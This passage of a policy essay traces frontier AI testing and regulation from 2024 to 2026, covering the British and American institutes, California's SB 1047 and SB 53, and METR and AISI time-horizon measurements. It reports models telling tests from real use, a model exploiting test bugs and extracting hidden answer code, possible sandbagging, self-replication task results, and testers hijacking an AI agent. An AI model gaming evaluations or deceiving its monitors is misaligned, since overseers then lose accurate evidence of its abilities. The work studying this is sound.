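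Limited access may have been another problem. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the model's June release, argues that AISI probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is an inference from Anthropic's silence, but the underlying concern is sound, because a tester with limited access may miss in a few weeks abilities that users have months to discover.

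### What the results changed

There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI delayed, restricted or altered either release because of the joint tests, although both companies had the initial findings in time to do so. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the testing as part of the company's work with outside experts. OpenAI acknowledged the institutes' evaluations in its safety report on o1 but did not include them. The companies may have made fixes without disclosing them.

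Neither result gave a strong reason to hold back a release. The models were close to ones that people could already use, and Claude's weak safeguards were typical of the industry. So the tests do not show how a company would have responded to an alarming finding. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already questioned in May 2024 whether voluntary testing was effective, Computer Weekly reported.

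The British government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. In their 2024 review, *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, expected this to give AISI more power and independence and to give developers more certainty. They did not present the plan as a response to any test result. AISI had tested 16 models by then, and they wrote that governments could use its findings to "decide if, when and how to intervene".

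### Seoul and the international network

Governments had meanwhile begun to discuss which findings should lead to action. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate safeguards. They named two such capabilities, helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight, but left the exact thresholds for later.

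Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. Each promised to publish a framework stating the level at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had crossed them.

Delegates at Seoul also had an interim version of the report that Bengio had been leading since Bletchley, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations nominated experts. AISI, which provided the secretariat, compared the report to the work of the UN's climate panel. The report summarised existing research on capabilities and risks and set out where scientists disagreed, but made no policy recommendations.

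Other countries were by now setting up institutes or giving the work to existing bodies. AISI formed partnerships with the French research institute Inria in February 2024 and with Canada's planned institute in May. In November, officials met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, was not among them.

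Joint testing was meant to let one country rely on another's results, so that a developer would not have to go through ten different tests. In the first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that needed no access agreement. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise examined how well models and their safeguards worked in languages other than English. According to the AI Security Institute, the network published another exercise in July 2025, on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These exercises improved testing methods but did not give governments a shared warning about an unreleased model.

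By February 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It had dropped the word "safety" from its name, as had the British and American institutes. Members published their points of agreement on evaluation, along with open questions, before that month's AI summit in India. Much of the cooperation was still between pairs of countries. Britain extended its partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026, and in June it issued a joint statement on AI safety and security with Germany, which had not been a founding member of the network in its own right.

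## Late 2024 to 2025: how much evidence a rule needs

While the British and American institutes were running their first joint tests in the autumn of 2024, politicians were arguing over whether to regulate frontier AI before it had caused serious harm. The tests could not settle the argument because they measured what existing models could do, and the people who wanted new rules were worried mostly about models nobody had built yet.

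### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". The report was the full version of the study that governments had agreed to support at Bletchley, and 96 experts contributed to it. It says that policymakers face the dilemma because AI progress is fast and unpredictable. Measures based on early, limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could find society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

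The experts disagreed about how urgent this was. Some thought AI-enabled biological attacks or a loss of control over AI were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model later that month. In a note added before publication, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. But there was no public information about how well o3 did on open-ended, real-world tasks. A developer can publish a benchmark score in a day, but researchers can't gather evidence about a model's effects until people use it.

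Bengio's report describes two kinds of early-warning system that might ease the dilemma. Some trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The choice matters most when a test is inconclusive, because a developer could then release the model under the first system but not under the second.

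The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), restates the dilemma with more emphasis on how slowly evidence arrives. Capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. It is also more critical of acting too early, which it says could entrench ineffective rules or even do harm.

It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. More testing alone will therefore not resolve the dilemma.

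In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### California's first attempt

California's legislature faced the dilemma before it had a name, when Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models above a certain cost and amount of training compute. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

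The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it set strict standards for large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

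Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The phrase seems to mean a study of how AI's abilities are changing and where they are heading. He did not say what such a study would have to show before he would sign a bill like SB 1047. He gave one example of the evidence-based work he wanted, the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing.

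Newsom also wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill would mainly have required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow such a protocol. Evidence may not have been the deciding factor. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

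### The governor's experts

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that he was working with leading researchers on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead the work. Li had criticised the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted, so the group was unlikely to recommend the same bill.

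Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. They took no position on any bill, but they argued that evidence should include more than harm already observed. For example, they wrote that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They said policymakers could also use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, such as tobacco, where companies delayed protection for consumers by suppressing independent research into their products.

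Bommasani and colleagues found that the evidence of risk had grown since the veto, and even since their March draft. OpenAI had rated its latest system a medium risk for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous action. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on a virology test.

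Much of this evidence came from the developers' own evaluators, who had no legal duty in California to publish it. The report therefore recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with rules that would produce more evidence: disclosure by developers, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

### What SB 53 requires

Three weeks later, Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to include disclosure rules based on the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect in January 2026.

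| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer submits it to the attorney general | Developer publishes it online and must follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| State oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
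| Main sanction | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The new law still defines a frontier model by its training compute, despite Newsom's complaint about regulating by size. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training that the 6ND formula leaves out. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

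Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers and did modest damage, its developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in this way. The law is meant to generate evidence, but this definition means it collects few reports of near misses, which are often the earliest evidence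 available.

Late amendments also weakened the bill before it reached the governor. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the internal risk assessments confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

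The experts' report probably influenced SB 53, since it came before the main amendments and the law's findings cite it. But Wiener had wanted to regulate frontier models since early 2024. The report probably did less to prompt the law than to shape its content, by favouring disclosure over liability, and to give Newsom a reason to sign it.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California returned to outside audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for them and another that creates a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

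*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. It calls the law a critical first step but says California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The study's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the governor's report, so the study is not an outside assessment.

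### When to restrict a company

Almost everyone in this debate wants governments to have more information. They disagree mainly about what would justify restricting what a company builds or releases.

One option is to agree on restrictions in advance and apply them only when a model reaches a measured level of capability. People who expect danger soon and people who doubt it can both accept such a rule, since it restricts nobody if the capability never appears. Many developers' safety frameworks already work this way. Anthropic's policy in early 2025 required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

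This approach fails if tests aren't good enough to detect the capability in time. Bommasani and colleagues called current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc", and the evaluation gap makes the problem worse. Regulators could instead act, as Anthropic does, whenever tests fail to rule out a danger. This would be safer, but it would restrict some harmless models, and the worse the tests were, the more of them it would restrict.

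In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more about governments that demand strong evidence before acting. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share what makes them look bad. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

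Casper and colleagues base their case on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because these impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

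Paperwork is also a burden, and Casper and colleagues assert that it is a small one without measuring it. Their historical examples, such as tobacco and the ozone layer, are also cases where the early warnings were right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give a counterexample in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But export controls are substantive rules, so this example is a better argument against banning models than against making developers report on them.

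Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses have to build products around a new capability and then reorganise their work to use those products. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

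Slow change would give governments time to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want them to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. They also want governments to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, hospitals and power grid operators could get help finding flaws in their own software, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully.

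They oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such restrictions would concentrate the market and could fail all at once if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one. They also think a state can't legitimately limit people's freedom based on risk estimates that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so for this reason.

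This argument is weakest on misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for businesses to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. They argue instead that defenders can benefit from the same tools as attackers if society invests in defence. They concede that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that governments have so far invested too little.

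Work on resilience also has to start before harm occurs. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI and so cannot wait until it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. Even that delay could matter a good deal to a hospital trying to repair its software. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that pre-deployment tests could give defenders more time if done well.

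SB 53 falls between these positions. It requires disclosure and incident reporting and protects whistleblowers, all of which Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Newsom's experts favour. It does not let the state block a release, which is the power they would be most likely to disagree about.

### The turn to national security

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had set the US government's reporting rules. The White House said that the order burdened companies and threatened American leadership in AI. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 election platform, and the decision was not a response to any evaluator's finding.

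The revocation ended developers' federal reporting duties. The detailed reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 went no further. The US AI Safety Institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived because they were voluntary.

Britain made a milder change. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also announced a new team, run with the Home Office, to study how criminals use AI to commit fraud or create images of child abuse.

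Much of the institute's work continued under the new name. It had already been testing for most of these threats, and it kept its researchers and its access to unreleased models. It also continued to study some effects on society, including how well chatbots can change people's political views. It published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. But by the end of that year, the government had not introduced the promised bill to put the institute on a statutory footing.

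On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in government for testing. Its mandate was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Newsom's veto message had used the same phrase to describe the institute's work. The phrase implies a preference for dangers that someone can already show. CAISI would also assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and oppose what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

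America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, gave CAISI more to do. It was to:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction
- look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy
- examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions
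- build national security evaluations with other agencies and research institutions, and keep them up to date

The plan also directed agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and called for research into how models work internally and how to control them. It did not legally require companies to submit their models, and it gave CAISI no money of its own. It also directed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

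Security testing continued, and in September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with another attack, CAISI's testers could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Unlike the joint tests of 2024, these findings led to public changes in a product, perhaps because a specific flaw is much easier to act on than a benchmark score.

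The United States also stepped back from the international effort to agree on the evidence. A Commerce Department official sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 International AI Safety Report, but the 2026 edition's list of countries does not include the United States. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI, which put SB 53 at risk before it had taken effect. Two months later, Wiener told a conference in Washington that it was absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, Broadband Breakfast reported. Members of Congress have since introduced several AI bills.

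## 2025 to May 2026: measuring how fast capability grows

How long a government can safely wait for evidence depends on how fast AI is improving, and until 2025 officials had no good measure of that speed. Benchmark scores rose with each new model, but a score can't exceed 100%, and models were reaching the top of new benchmarks faster and faster. Nobody could combine a rise from 10% to 30% on one test with a rise from 60% to 70% on another to get a rate of progress.

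METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) to put models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, on a single scale. The scale uses hours of human work, which a minister can understand without knowing anything about the tests. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a single number, the doubling time, describes how fast it grows.

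AISI adopted the method for its cyber tests. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, calls time horizons inexact because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. AISI uses them anyway because it wants a measure of autonomy that shows a trend, and because it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare.

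### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's researchers started with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The 66 shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each.

To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. For 21 tasks, it had no usable timings and relied on researchers' estimates.

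The researchers then ran 12 frontier models on the tasks, about eight times per task, and marked each run as a success or a failure. They fitted a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes a person and p is the model's chance of success, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This makes the probability of success a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the successes and failures. The 50% horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The value of β controls how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer.

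Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If β were 0.86, its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes, and it would succeed on about 36% of 220-minute tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so users who need a model to succeed 80% of the time have to give it tasks much shorter than its better-known 50% horizon.

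In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3 in about six years, which is nearly 12 doublings. The line fitted to all the leading models gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord inferred from this that if models can complete a task 50% of the time now, models about 14 months later should complete it 80% of the time. He assumed that the 50% horizon is four times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of two doublings. If it were six times as long, the wait would be nearly 18 months.

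METR corrects some common misreadings of time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. For example, a two-hour horizon at 50% doesn't mean a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

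METR's experts were also new to each task. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. By that measure, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours could take someone who knows the system half an hour to an hour and a half. A government department assessing whether AI could replace its staff should therefore be wary of reading the horizon as hours of their time.

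### Faster growth and vaguer numbers

METR revised its estimates in January 2026 using a larger set of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The set includes 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as METR got with its old tasks and an updated list of models. But for models released since 2023 it was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks, and for models released since 2024 it was 89 days.

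Part of this apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. Switching to the new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so growth looked faster even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new set is better, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Measuring capability depends more on long tasks as models improve. METR's longest task takes less than 30 hours, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how easily such a figure can change. It explains a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

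The post also describes what happened when METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve and pushed the 50% point further out. Leaving out tasks that METR had made public gave a horizon of about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public research problems. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

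A commenter writing on METR's behalf replied to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on LessWrong, and agreed that there were too few long tasks and that Opus 4.6's true horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately. But the commenter argued that differences between models were generally significant. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so much of the error cancels out when models are compared.

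METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test set were 16 hours or longer. METR had already warned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models could do nearly every task in the set, and in May it added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

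Cheating made the 50% horizon even harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke a task's rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

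METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

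Even people who followed the numbers closely underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the forecast length in February, and Mythos Preview probably reached at least two thirds of it in March.

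### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The British government's AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. The report combines results from two years of tests on more than 30 frontier models, without naming the models or companies.

The best-known results were in hacking, where the best models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time and had begun to complete expert-level ones. AISI also used METR's method to estimate the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time. That length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the real doubling time might be shorter.

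Performance on software tasks rose similarly. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of tasks that would take an expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

In biology and chemistry, AISI compared models with people who had PhDs or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% on its biology questions, and models first beat them in early 2024. The best models have since scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, or about 61%. On questions about failed experiments, the experts scored 44% and models beat them by almost 90% in relative terms, which implies a score above 80%. By mid-2025, models could also look at photographs of laboratory work and give better advice than experts.

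Better advice does not always lead to a successful experiment, so AISI tested some of the models' written instructions in a laboratory and found that they could work. It also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Models still struggled to design plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. AISI gave no doubling time for biology. Its tests there compared the quality of answers, which has no obvious measure in hours.

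The institute's tests for loss of control had mixed results. On simplified versions of the tasks a model would need to copy itself across the internet, models' success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. They did better at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, than at the later ones. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, though it couldn't rule out that some models had done so and hidden it.

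### What ministers and Parliament did with it

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that officials would use the findings to inform policy and guide their work with developers, and that publication would give the public a clearer account of what AI could do. Regulation would not change, and existing regulators would deal with AI according to how people used it. DSIT added in its press release that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of AI's real-world risks.

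Five weeks later, on 26 January 2026, the House of Lords discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the official record, republished by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted the report's warning that loss of control could in the worst case be catastrophic and irreversible, and urged the government to talk to other countries about safety controls. The minister replied that the institute's research was "advice the Government listen to and take very seriously", but said most AI should be regulated at the point of use.

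A Liberal Democrat peer then asked why the government had neither published a consultation nor drafted a law, though its manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The minister would not speculate about future legislation. She later told the House that AISI had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months, "with continued growth almost certain". That claim was more confident than the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which AISI had asked readers not to treat its results as a forecast. Nobody in the exchange mentioned the eight-month doubling time.

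The government gave much the same answer in March. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written reply to a question about loss of control, AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited AISI's research and said ministers would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. He didn't say how large or fast-growing a capability would have to be to count as a serious gap. Both sides cited the report as an authority in these exchanges, but it didn't change the government's position.

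### From eight months to 4.7

AISI's estimate was already out of date. In February 2026 its researchers calculated that the 80% horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. By the time they published this figure in May, they had also tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were well above the new trend. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

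The drop from eight months to 4.7 partly reflects a change in the period measured, so it does not show that progress sped up by 70% over one winter. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered models going back to early 2023, while the February estimate started in late 2024 and so left out the slower early period. AISI had also based the first figure on experts' estimates of task lengths, and by May it had timed people on more than a third of the tasks. METR's estimates also give shorter doubling times when they start from later dates.

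| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Software | 50% | 2019 | 6.8 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | 2019 | 6.5 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | 2024 | 2.9 |
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | Early 2023 | 8 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 |
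| AISI, from METR's data, May 2026 | Software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 |

Small differences in doubling time soon add up. If the horizon starts at h0 and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks. With a doubling time of eight months, two years of growth would give

16 × 2^(24/8) = 16 × 8 = 128 minutes

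or about two hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would give

16 × 2^(24/4.7) ≈ 16 × 34 ≈ 550 minutes

or about nine hours.

The formula can also estimate when the horizon will reach a given length. Growing from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day is a 30-fold increase, or nearly five doublings. At the slower rate, that would happen around the end of 2028, and at the faster rate, in August 2027. A health service might want to replace its oldest computer systems before AI can reliably do a day's worth of expert hacking. A three-year programme begun in September 2025 would finish just in time at the slower rate and a year late at the faster one.

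So far, progress appears to have outpaced even the faster trend. In mid-2026, AISI put the frontier at roughly two hours under the same test limits, though it had slightly changed its curve-fitting method. Projected from Sonnet 4.5, the February trend would have reached two hours in November 2026, and the eight-month trend in September 2027.

### Why the cyber estimate is uncertain

AISI's researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their estimate. Only six of their tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. If those six are unusually easy for AI, the estimated horizons of the newest models will be too high and the trend too steep; if they are unusually hard, the horizons will be too low and the trend too shallow.

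The researchers also have only a few human timings for these six tasks, and different experts could have been faster or slower. METR estimates that in its own data, 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses were within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated length most for the tasks that look longest, so correcting this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

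The trend is also based on just a few models. AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, but the check can't reveal a problem with the tasks, which were the same every time.

A more basic problem is that the newest models hardly fail. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without failures, AISI can't use the logistic curve to locate where success begins to drop off. If a model succeeds at every task up to 12 hours long, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200. AISI can say that the horizon is long, but it has little basis for an upper limit.

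AISI can calculate a horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeed too often. The limit also makes models comparable over time, but some failures come from running out of tokens. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and thinks the models would do better with more. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges that spring, and GPT-5.5 completed one. The ranges had no active defenders, and the models started with access to the networks.

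### How the test budget changes the trend

AISI found that the token limit holds back some models more than others, so it can distort the estimated doubling time as well as make the measured horizons too short. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported work with the security company Irregular showing that recent models solved more cyber tasks with larger token budgets. AISI then tested the effect more widely.

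In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used results from 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. They let a model spend far more tokens than usual, summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up, and keep submitting new answers. In the cyber tests, the software showed the model whether it had succeeded, as a real hacker would usually find out.

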